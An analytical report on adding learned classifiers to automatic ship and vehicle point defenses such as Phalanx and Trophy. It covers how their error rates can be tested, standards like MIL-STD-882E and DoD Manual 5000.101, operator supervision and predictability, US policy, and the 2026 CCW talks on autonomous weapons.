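Live test data on ship defenses are hard to get. Safety restrictions prevent some realistic close-range tests on ships with crews, so the Navy uses a remotely controlled destroyer, the former USS Paul F. Foster. The ship is in poor condition after nearly 50 years of service. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that cleaning one of its tanks with low-pressure water blew a hole in it. The Navy expects to retire the ship in fiscal 2029 and has not chosen a replacement, according to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald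 R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*. In early 2025, unplanned maintenance prevented a series of live missile firings aboard USS Gerald R. Ford. The Navy needs those firings to validate the simulation that predicts how well the carrier's defenses would stop anti-ship missiles, and at the time of the report it had not rescheduled them.

Good simulations reduce the need for live firings. GAO describes a Navy model that took decades of steady funding and data collection, and officials told the auditors that it had cut the number of live tests by at least half. This is a reason to build a similar model of birds and drones, though that work could also take decades.

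Vehicle defenses have the same shortage. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* reports 39 live-fire tests of Trophy on an Abrams tank in fiscal 2022, some of them with concrete walls, gunfire or a turning turret. Trophy intercepted "most" of the threats, and DOT&E judged the tests adequate for assessing the system's effectiveness. Even 39 interceptions out of 39 would have supported only the conclusion that the failure rate was below about 7%.

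DOT&E's later *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* calls Trophy effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles" and leaves the details to classified reports. It describes a defense against rockets and missiles, so it offers no evidence about drones or learned classifiers. The Army chapter of the 2025 annual report has no entry for active protection systems. The Navy tested the carrier's self-defense against drones and small boats in July 2022, and DOT&E put those results in a classified report as well.

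Testers can check how the software labels a drone by flying it past the sensor, which is much cheaper than firing at it. Live firings are still needed to test the rest of the sequence, including whether the label arrives early enough for the gun to hit the drone.

### What official guidance asks

*MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's general safety standard, requires programs to eliminate hazards where possible and minimize the risk from the rest. It sorts software functions into five control categories, from software that controls hazardous equipment with no time for anyone to intervene, down to software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity of a possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyze and test the software. A classifier that only draws a box on an operator's screen would need less analysis and testing than one that clears shots in automatic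 mode.

At the strictest level, engineers analyze the code. For a learned classifier, this shows how the program multiplies its parameters but very little about which birds it will clear. The standard also cautions against estimating software's failure probability from past data, a method engineers use for hardware, but such estimates are most of the evidence available for a classifier.

A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, an American defense-industry association, noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. Another presentation at the conference laid out the steps toward a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued one. A May 2026 U.S. Air Force supplement, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still builds on MIL-STD-882E and its control categories.

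The armed services also have their own safety reviews, separate from the legal review of new weapons. In the Navy, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines a program's safety evidence before the weapon reaches the fleet. It does not normally publish its findings, so outsiders can't see what error rate it would accept from a classifier. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes how the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command has been adapting its methods for certifying this kind of software, at a time when the Army wants new capabilities quickly and has limited resources.

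The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the most specific requirements. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and concentrates on supervised learning, the kind used in drone classifiers. Testers must keep an independent data set that developers never see. This set has to include objects unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time. The manual also calls for tests with deliberately deceptive inputs and for tests of the model inside the complete system, since compressing a model to fit a weapon's computer can change its behavior. Testers must also consider how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope.

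The manual leaves the number of trials to the testers. They have to define what counts as adequate, for instance by measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match real operations. Two testers could both follow the manual and still require very different amounts of evidence for the same gun.

The Department of Defense issued two guidebooks in 2025. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), released in February, covers tests during development, and a companion released in September covers autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The office that produced them says in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging. Technical measures of a model also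 may not reflect how well the system performs in operations (CNAS, 2025).

Older test institutions developed around physical machines. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the Air Force founded its test center in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. An aircraft's wing changes between test flights only if someone rebuilds it, but a classifier can change whenever someone loads a new file.

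The guidance may soon change too, because DOT&E plans to overhaul its policies and manuals with other Pentagon offices. GAO (2026) found that staff reductions since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop does not mean that 92 active weapons lost oversight.

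### What still counts after an update

Lockheed Martin says testing is part of the reason it can deliver machine-learning updates to Aegis quickly. The updates are added to software that is already certified, and the company has automated the tests, so a process that took months now takes days or hours.

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes a slower process. The office had too little data to judge the effectiveness of most of the recent Aegis versions. It found one version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. Testing also repeatedly raised concerns about software stability in the display system and an older radar. A March 2025 test aboard the cruiser USS Chosin lost time to the ship's mechanical problems. The Navy expects to accredit its simulation suite for the newest version in fiscal 2028.

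The two accounts are compatible, since DOT&E evaluates whole ships and does not discuss the weights files, while Lockheed Martin describes how fast it can retrain a model and rerun tests. Rerunning old tests after a change, called regression testing, shows whether the new version still handles the recorded cases. A computer can do this in minutes, but it can't supply cases that nobody has recorded. In the earlier example, 30,000 new tracks take 15 days to arrive, so a model replaced every three days would never reach that total.

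The contractor altered Iron Fist's software and calibration many times during the 2022 tests, and DOT&E, the independent tester, concluded that it could not use those tests to assess the production system's effectiveness. The Army planned to repeat the tests, and DOT&E advised it to use the earlier results as well "where appropriate".

One way to carry evidence forward is to compare the two versions directly. The new version can be wrong only about an object that the old version also got wrong, or about one on which the two disagree. Therefore

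new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of objects on which they disagree

Suppose the old version made no errors in 30,000 trials, and the new version then agrees with it on 30,000 newly recorded tracks of the same kind. The old version's error rate and the rate of disagreement are each below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the new version's error rate is below 2 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence. Analysts don't need to identify the objects in the new tracks if the versions agree on all of them. If the versions disagree on 40, analysts only have to identify those 40.

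The method fails for cases the update was meant to change. If engineers retrained the model to recognize a new drone, the two versions should classify that drone differently, so the old evidence can't be used to judge the new version's performance on it. Retraining can also make a model worse at recognizing familiar drones, as in the simulation by Luo and colleagues.

Repeated testing on the same data causes a subtler problem. A classifier whose true error rate is 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. If developers test 20 such versions, each on different data, and keep one that passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. Random variation in training easily produces such versions, as the nine training runs by White and colleagues illustrate. The manual's withheld test set protects against this only as long as testers keep its results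 from influencing the next version.

### Evidence from shadow operation

The strongest reply to these difficulties is to gather evidence before the classifier controls anything. In shadow operation, the classifier runs on the weapon's real sensors and records which objects it would have cleared for fire, while the old gates and the crew still make the decisions. Engineers do not change the model during this period, so every recorded track is evidence about the same version.

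Ten ships that each see 2,000 harmless tracks a day would collect 600,000 in a month. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the log would contain about 60 wrong clearances. Engineers could study these mistakes and, if the errors are independent, use them to place the true rate between roughly 0.008% and 0.013%. Checking the log is easy far from any conflict, because nearly every clearance there is wrong. Ships in different seas would also record a wider variety of tracks than ships in one harbor.

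Shadow operation gives almost no information about missed threats, so testers would have to fly their own drones. If the classifier recognized 90 of 100 independent flights, they could claim with 95% confidence that it recognizes at least about 84% of drones like those. That rate may be good enough for a gun that would otherwise ignore every slow drone. But the test would not include an enemy's new drone models, which the enemy has no reason to show in peacetime.

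The classifier's role determines which of these errors matters most. If it decides only about slow objects and the old gates still handle missiles, its main danger is a wrongful shot, which is easy to measure in shadow operation. A veto over missile engagements looks more cautious but is harder to justify, because the evidence it needs is much harder to collect. Showing that the classifier rejects fewer than 1 in 100 missiles would take 300 different missiles without a rejection. Engineers can replay recordings of real engagements for every new version, but 40 recorded missiles without a rejection would show only that the rate is below about 7%.

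Current guidance supports parts of this approach. The Pentagon's manual calls for monitoring after a system enters service, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and a way to return to an earlier version. DOT&E wants to use data from early operations and to build diagnostics into software. The manual does not require shadow operation, and none of the makers described earlier has published a shadow record for a point defense.

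The approach would be weaker for vehicles in towns, because a log there would include civilian drones that the classifier had labeled correctly but that the weapon should not shoot. Analysts would have to find out separately who was flying each drone.

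## Predictability and the narrow envelope under a learned classifier

The five reasons for accepting automatic fire were developed for weapons with fixed gates: there is little time to react, the targets are objects, the envelope is narrow, the weapon is predictable, and an operator can stop it. Most of these reasons still hold when a classifier can veto fire. When its role is to permit fire, all five become harder to defend, though to very different degrees. This section starts with predictability because people use the word for several properties.

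### Three meanings of predictability

Software engineers often call a program predictable if the same input always gives the same output. A frozen classifier is normally repeatable in this sense. This helps investigators but does little for a crew, because no two gulls return exactly the same echo and nobody knows the next echo in advance.

Commanders want to know which objects the weapon will fire on. If it uses a speed gate, a ship can tell a helicopter pilot what speed to stay below. Nobody can give a pilot comparable advice about a classifier, because no simple way of flying is sure to keep the helicopter's score below the firing threshold.

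Commanders also need to foresee the effects of a shot, including where stray rounds will go. Fixed gates never guaranteed that, and stray rounds hit USS Missouri in 1991. A classifier in the permission role lets the gun fire at low, slow objects, often on land. A drone 50 m up and 600 m away is less than 5 degrees above the horizon, so rounds that miss it pass low over whatever lies beyond.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that a military AI system should be both predictable and understandable, doing what people expect for reasons they can follow. A weapon can be either without being the other. After months of shadow operation, a crew might know that its gun almost never clears gulls but not know why. The Patriot criteria that the Tornado met in 2003 were easy to understand, yet apparently nobody had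 foreseen the result.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) write in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend on the user and the surroundings. A crew that has watched its classifier for a year in the North Sea can predict much of its behavior there, but much less in the Persian Gulf, where the birds and civilian traffic are different.

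| Property | Fixed gates | Frozen classifier, veto role | Frozen classifier, permission role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recording gives the same decision | Yes | Normally | Normally |
| Crew can foresee what will draw fire | Anything that passes the gates | Nothing outside the old gates, and perhaps not everything inside them | Nothing outside the widened gates, but only an error rate inside them |
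| Crew can foresee the effects | Partly | As before | Less well, because the gun fires at lower targets and in new places |

If the classifier can only veto engagements, it cannot make the weapon fire at anything new, but the weapon may hold fire when the crew expects it to shoot. Sailors who could once predict that the weapon would fire at a missile travelling at 300 m/s now also have to consider whether the classifier will reject it.

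The permission role has a more serious problem, which Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) traces to data. Representative data is hard to collect in combat, so an autonomous weapon may not perform as well in use as it did in testing. It will also have failures that Holland Michel, when UNIDIR released the report, called "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He said such failures set autonomous systems apart from other complex weapons.

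"Wide" is too strong for a point defense, because the classifier cannot make the weapon fire outside the widened gates. Individual errors are harder to foresee than their number. In the earlier example, about 21 harmless tracks enter a 90-degree sector of the widened gates in an hour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one wrong clearance to fire in that hour is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. At 0.1% it is about 2%, a risk the commander can weigh before switching the gun on.

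Those figures hold only while the birds and the weather resemble the ones in the test, and Holland Michel's objection still applies here. Long experience in one place doesn't remove the errors either. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, lists missed detections as one of four general ways self-driving cars crash in San Francisco, where companies have done most of their development and driving.

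### Time, targets and scope

A veto uses up some of the time that automatic mode exists to save. A supersonic missile that the radar detects at 18.5 km reaches the ship in about 25 seconds, and the gun must open fire about five seconds before impact. That leaves 19 seconds or so, which is plenty for a classifier that needs 5.5 seconds of data, like the Birmingham network. If the radar first detects the missile at 6 km, less than three seconds remain and the label comes too late. The designers must decide what the weapon does in that case. If it fires without a label, the veto does no harm in the most urgent cases, but if it holds fire, the veto defeats the purpose of automatic mode. On a tank, the grenade would always arrive before the label.

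The permission role has nearly the opposite difficulty, since one slow drone often leaves enough time for a person to decide. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article that questions whether human control is the key to safe AI, cites ship self-defense as a case in which a weapon works less well with a person in the loop. That is convincing for supersonic missiles or ten drones at once, but not for a single quadcopter 600 m away.

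A designer could limit automatic fire to cases where time is short. The weapon might fire without the operator's approval only when it counts more than three drones, the most that the operator in the earlier example could handle. But birds in a flock resemble each other, so a classifier that mistakes one for a drone may well mistake four, and the flock would then trigger automatic fire.

Lowering the minimum speed from 100 m/s to 5 m/s makes it harder to ensure that point defenses fire only at objects. The old minimum excluded birds, pedestrians, cars, boats and most helicopters, while the new one excludes little more than people on foot. A truck driving toward the gun at 15 m/s would pass the speed and course gates, and so would a person flying a paraglider. A quadcopter carries no crew, unlike some aircraft that Phalanx may engage, and a veto could stop some shots at crewed aircraft. But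 whether the weapon still fires only at uncrewed objects would depend on the classifier or on some added limit, such as a minimum height.

Schuller argued that a person who describes a target precisely has selected it, provided the machine keeps to the description. A gate is such a description. A weapon with a classifier has two descriptions. One is the word "drone" in the designers' requirement, and the other is the boundary that training produced in the parameters, which nobody wrote. The two mostly agree. When they don't, as with the simulated network that labeled most air taxis as drones, it is hard to say that anyone decided to attack what the weapon fires at.

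Defenders of the permission role can answer that people wrote the outer gates and knowingly accepted some errors inside them, just as gunners accept that some rounds will miss. I think this is right in principle, but it requires users to know the error rate.

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from the law-of-war center at West Point, raises the legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Explainability and accuracy are separate, though. A classifier could correctly tell drones from birds 999 times in 1,000 even if its makers couldn't explain any of its classifications.

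### Four hard cases

If a hobbyist in a harbor flies a quadcopter toward a warship to film it, the old gates exclude it, with or without a classifier veto. In the permission role, the classifier correctly labels it a drone and the weapon may fire. A more accurate classifier makes this more likely, because it recognizes drones more reliably but still cannot distinguish a hobbyist's from an attacker's.

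The crew could leave the permission role off in port, or require an operator's approval there. Both options depend on predicting where hobbyists are likely to fly, which is much easier than predicting a classifier's errors. Both also weaken protection in harbors, where an attacker can launch a drone from a nearby street.

A ship's own drone causes similar trouble when it returns, because it flies slowly and straight at the ship. It may carry no identification friend or foe transponder, and transponders fail, as the Tornado's did. The crew could define a return corridor in which the weapon does not fire. However, a corridor 20 degrees wide leaves an eighteenth of the horizon without automatic cover, and an enemy could find it by watching one landing. The fire control system itself would also have to enforce the corridor, because a published return procedure did not protect the Tornado.

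The third case is a stork circling over a column of armored vehicles. If designers have dropped the course test to catch hovering drones, only the classifier can prevent a launch at the bird. At the update rate in the earlier gull example, the classifier labels the bird about 2,200 times in ten minutes, so even a rare error has many chances to cause a launch. Every vehicle in the column may also run the same software, so a bird that one vehicle misclassifies could draw interceptors from several at once, with soldiers on foot nearby. Restoring the course test would protect the stork, but it would also stop the weapon from engaging drones that hover and drop grenades.

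The hardest case is a classifier that also recognizes people or vehicles, which the Defense Innovation Unit wants for its turret project. Once a network has a class for people, whether the weapon may attack them depends on a list of permitted classes. Changing that list could take one setting, and the weapon would look the same from outside.

A fixed limit on elevation would help because it applies however the classifier labels a target. If the gun could not aim lower than 2 degrees above horizontal in automatic mode, it could not aim at a person on level ground. It could still engage a drone 21 m above the gun's height at 600 m, or 3.5 m above it at 100 m. The limit would not protect people on hillsides or upper floors, and it would prevent the gun from engaging drones that fly close to the ground. Person recognition could also be used to veto firing when a camera detects someone behind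 the target.

### The record of supervising operators

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defense systems, including Phalanx but no vehicle APS, and studied five cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. The remaining job is small but impossibly complex, because operators do little until the software errs and must then understand the whole situation at once.

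Drawing on public sources, Bode and Watts report that five close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. This is how fast the weapons can react, so there may be more time when an object appears far away. Still, six seconds is barely enough for one five-second decision.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending. The system had given the airliner a new track number without his knowledge and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data through a data link and did not fire.

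In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. According to the Iranian account, warnings of cruise missiles had gone out, the operator could not reach his superiors, and he had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think that the crew probably fired manually, because an airliner's flight would not have matched the software's fixed criteria for a cruise missile. If so, the system would not have fired automatically under those criteria.

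These are studies of failures, so they show how supervision goes wrong but not how often. Most of the weapons had longer ranges than point-defense weapons. The cases also provide little direct evidence about learned recognition. Bode and Watts describe Patriot's algorithm as "trained on a data set", but the British inquiry describes broad classification criteria, as in a rule-based system.

### Whether an opaque score delays a stop

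Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control over a targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them, and they must be able to question the machine's choice.

A crew can learn a classifier's weaknesses without reading its parameters, though an update can make this knowledge wrong overnight.

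A learned classifier's individual choices are harder to question. An operator can check a displayed speed, height and heading against other knowledge, such as the usual route of an airliner, but cannot do this with a score of 0.97. Designers could add an explanation, for example by highlighting the part of the picture that most affected the score, but Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, warn that attackers can manipulate explanations too. In one study they describe, a slightly altered picture of a truck still got the label "truck", but the software's explanation highlighted only the cloudy sky behind it.

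Amoroso and colleagues see human operators as a fail-safe, since no person would make the mistake in their title. That works for a large, clear picture of a bus but less well for a drone six pixels wide, particularly if the classifier uses the same camera, because the software and the operator are judging the same blurred image. A second sensor gives a better check. Bode and Watts quote Thales, the maker of the Crotale missile system, as saying that radar shows that something is flying, while the infrared camera it added can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

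Experience can also teach operators the wrong habit. An operator who sees dozens of correct clearances during a mass attack learns to leave the stop button alone, but in a quiet month, when every clearance is wrong, the screen may show exactly the same scores. In the accidents, the Patriot crew believed its software when it was wrong, and the Vincennes crew overlooked a correct display.

One remedy is a deliberate pause before firing, which slow drones allow but missiles do not. If a drone approaching at 30 m/s is detected at 600 m and labeled 5.5 seconds later, it is then 435 m away. During a five-second pause, with a camera picture on the operator's screen, it would come in to 285 m, still well outside the 100 m line. Devitt (2023) asks how people can stay responsible for systems that run much faster or slower than human thought, and a pause like this is part of an answer for single drones.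 With ten drones at once, the operator would have half a second per picture.

Opacity itself has not yet been shown to make a timely stop less likely. The Patriot crew trusted criteria that a person could read, so pressure and training can produce the same failure without a learned score. An experiment could test this by giving crews the same tracks and time, and varying only whether the screen shows a score, the measured speed and height, or a picture.

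### Readable rules or bounded errors

Both readable rules and human judgment have led to errors, some of which a classifier might have prevented. In 1988, the Aegis system could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to its operators, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Airbus A300 for an F-14, a fighter about a third as long. Software that estimated the target's length from its radar echo might have revealed the mistake, though the crew had already missed a correct altitude reading and might have missed this one too.

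An article in War on the Rocks argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from other solutions to real worries about AI. Bode and Watts agree that control over these weapons is often illusory, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that decades of automatic air defense have lowered the standard of supervision people consider acceptable, so the old gates were already too low a baseline for judging a classifier.

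Amoroso and colleagues write that purely defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome are not considered problematic, because they fire at materiel and can protect inhabited areas at speeds no person could match. For learned systems they want a high level of human control, since an attacker can make an otherwise predictable system fail abruptly. Both judgments would apply to a Phalanx with a neural network, and Amoroso and colleagues do not say in their article which should prevail.

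One option is to limit where and when the weapon operates and what type of target it engages, and to accept that nobody can read the classifier's rule within those limits. Spazian and colleagues allow for something like this, finding that autonomy constrained to specific tasks and conditions could be lawful if people apply the law throughout the weapon's life. They also caution that safeguards can add complexity and weaken oversight.

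The approach is most convincing on the open sea. A ship with no friendly aircraft nearby could switch on the permission role for an hour during a raid, and the most likely error would be firing at a gull. In a town, the same error rate would send rounds over houses, and restricting the hours or sector would not exclude civilian drones. Vehicles need protection from drones in such places, so an APS would use these limits most where they are hardest to set.

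Spazian and colleagues also describe a paradox about responsibility. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a harm they could not specifically anticipate, but everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself count as anticipating harm. A measured error rate makes the paradox less severe for a point defense. A commander who knows that the gun has a 2% chance of clearing a harmless object for engagement in the next hour has anticipated the harm, even without knowing which object it will be. Knowing only that the weapon "uses AI" gives the commander no such figure to weigh, and none of the makers described earlier has published one.

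## National policy and treaty talks

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own, both before formal development and before it reaches the forces. Most point defenses are exempt from both approvals.

### Who escapes senior review

The exemption applies when an operator supervises the weapon and its targets are materiel (equipment, not people). The weapon must be defending either the crewed ship or vehicle that carries it or a base where people are stationed. The attack must also be time-critical or a saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive together to overwhelm the defense. A Phalanx firing at a supersonic missile qualifies easily.

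None of these conditions concerns how the software recognizes a target. Read literally, they would let a maker add any classifier and keep the exemption. But a classifier in the permission role lets the weapon fire at new kinds of objects, some of which fit the conditions badly.

| Condition | Classifier in the veto role | Classifier in the permission role |
|---|---|---|
| An operator supervises | Met | Met |
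| Targets are materiel | Met | Met for drones, lost if the weapon may also select people |
| Local defense of a crewed ship, vehicle or base | Met | Met |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Met | Met for ten drones at once, doubtful for one, hard to argue for a drone that hovers and films |

The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds, so a Navy lawyer could fairly call a drone 20 seconds away time-critical. But the exemption exists because waiting for approval would leave the ship undefended, and an operator with a magnified picture has time to approve one shot at one quadcopter. In practice, the service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether it qualifies for the exemption, and that service also wants the upgrade.

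The directive's rule on modified weapons applies only when a change takes a weapon outside an earlier approval. Phalanx entered service decades before the directive first appeared in 2012 and has no such approval, so the rule has little effect on it. The services must still test software changes, so their own testers would examine a retrained drone classifier, but possibly no one else would.

### American policy in 2026

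On June 8, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The directive was apparently the national security memorandum that, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. If so, the deadline fell in the first week of September.

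It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption has changed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo with deadlines for a new headquarters meant to bring together the military's drone efforts. The article does not mention the directive, which is weak evidence for or against a revision.

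In April, the Pentagon quietly approved a revised version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at in combat. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that a new chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a human initiates actions.

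The first arrangement resembles the automatic mode of Phalanx, although no public account describes AI in the gun's software. Armed forces had already accepted this division of labor between people and machines for a few defensive weapons with narrow engagement envelopes, and the doctrine extends it to targeting in general. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

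Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is true of Phalanx only if Phalanx contains no AI. Adding a classifier that cleared shots in automatic mode would make the statement false. The statement may already be false if the U.S. Army's Trophy systems contain the AI that Egozi describes, but that is unconfirmed.

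Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in a later memo, on November 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

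The memo responds to a real problem, a surge of unauthorized drone flights over American bases, and delay is risky. But if an official refuses to switch on the permission role until testers have recorded 30,000 harmless tracks, that refusal now goes on record as a risk. Vincent mentions no matching record for approving a system too early, which is also risky because hobbyists fly near bases.

### Does the 2026 definition cover a CIWS?

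International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

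The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It actually finished early on September 5, because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

Before the adoption, which took place without a vote, the chair, Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood its definition, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them. A CIWS can therefore fall within the definition even if its purpose is defensive.

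In den Bosch also distinguished two ways people can specify targets. They may pick out a particular group, such as one enemy formation they have identified, or they may set a category and leave the system to decide which objects within it to engage. In the second case, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Phalanx's gates set a category of fast, closing objects that could hit the ship. On this reading, Phalanx and Trophy both count as lethal autonomous weapons, with or without a classifier.

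An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), explicitly kept a system within the definition even if a human operator set the target parameters, and even if users could employ it only to damage objects. Including systems that only damage objects contradicts the participant in the 2016 Red Cross meeting who said that such defenses were not "lethal" because they were anti-materiel. Schuller argues that a person who describes a target precisely has selected it. That argument may still matter for responsibility, but it would not have taken a weapon out of the draft's scope.

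Whether a weapon counts depends on what it can do, so a Phalanx in manual mode probably counts too, since the crew can switch it to automatic. A turret such as Bullfrog would count only if its software could fire without the operator's approval.

Türkiye accepted the report with reservations. Its delegate called the definition descriptive and open to later revision. She also said Türkiye understood a paragraph on human control as not ruling out autonomous functions that a person has authorized in advance, including self-protection. This interpretation would cover every weapon described here. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on record, but this does not mean that the other states share it.

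### From "predictable" to "can be understood"

The requirements on predictability changed twice in two months. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft, which barred the use of autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. The draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and testing to include realistic and varied environments.

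On September 3, in den Bosch presented a revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he said that some delegations did not regard those terms as agreed concepts in the law of war, so he had added text to explain them. He had also weakened a related requirement to say only that a weapon "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands it.

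The final version omits all four terms, as well as the references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

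In den Bosch described what remained in the report when he presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report also calls for human control and judgment, and Human Rights Watch notes that it restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war.

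Fixed gates would have passed the July test easily, but a frozen classifier would have had more trouble, mainly because its makers usually cannot explain individual errors. Under the adopted wording, a navy could argue that a measured false-positive rate is enough to make the weapon's effects understandable. The phrase "in different circumstances" limits that argument, because a rate measured in one region is poor evidence of the rate in another.

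None of these accounts mentions a rule written specifically for systems that learn from data. The September 3 draft included safeguards on reliability and bias, which Armenia's delegate welcomed. Requirements on how developers collect training data would naturally fall under design and development, but the final text no longer contains those two words.

### Two more years

The elements are not binding, and the next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years. Before it opened on November 16, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), asking it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

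In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW members. By September, the count had risen to 76 states, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the treaty's 128 members, a majority. By the November conference, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. But decisions required consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other states for formal negotiations failed.

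The conference closed early on Saturday, November 21, with a compromise that Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as two more years of work. According to another Anews report, the expert group is to develop an instrument in that time and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate and pointed out that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

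States that lose patience could write a treaty elsewhere, a risk that in den Bosch raised with Reuters in March. Such a treaty would probably not bind the main makers of the weapons described here. The United States makes Phalanx, Israel makes Trophy and Iron Fist, and both governments opposed the November proposal.

### What each side would permit

| Party | Position | Likely effect on a point defense with a classifier |
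|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest to military objectives by nature | Fire at missiles allowed if the weapon is predictable enough, fire at armed consumer drones doubtful |
| Stop Killer Robots | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest | Depends on whether an operator who can only stop the weapon controls it |
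| Human Rights Watch | A binding protocol soon, with bans on some systems and rules for others | Depends on the protocol, but it objected to losing the predictability terms |
| United States | No new binding rules, because existing law is enough | Left to American policy |
| Russia | No additional restrictions, and each state chooses its own forms of human control | Left to Russian policy |

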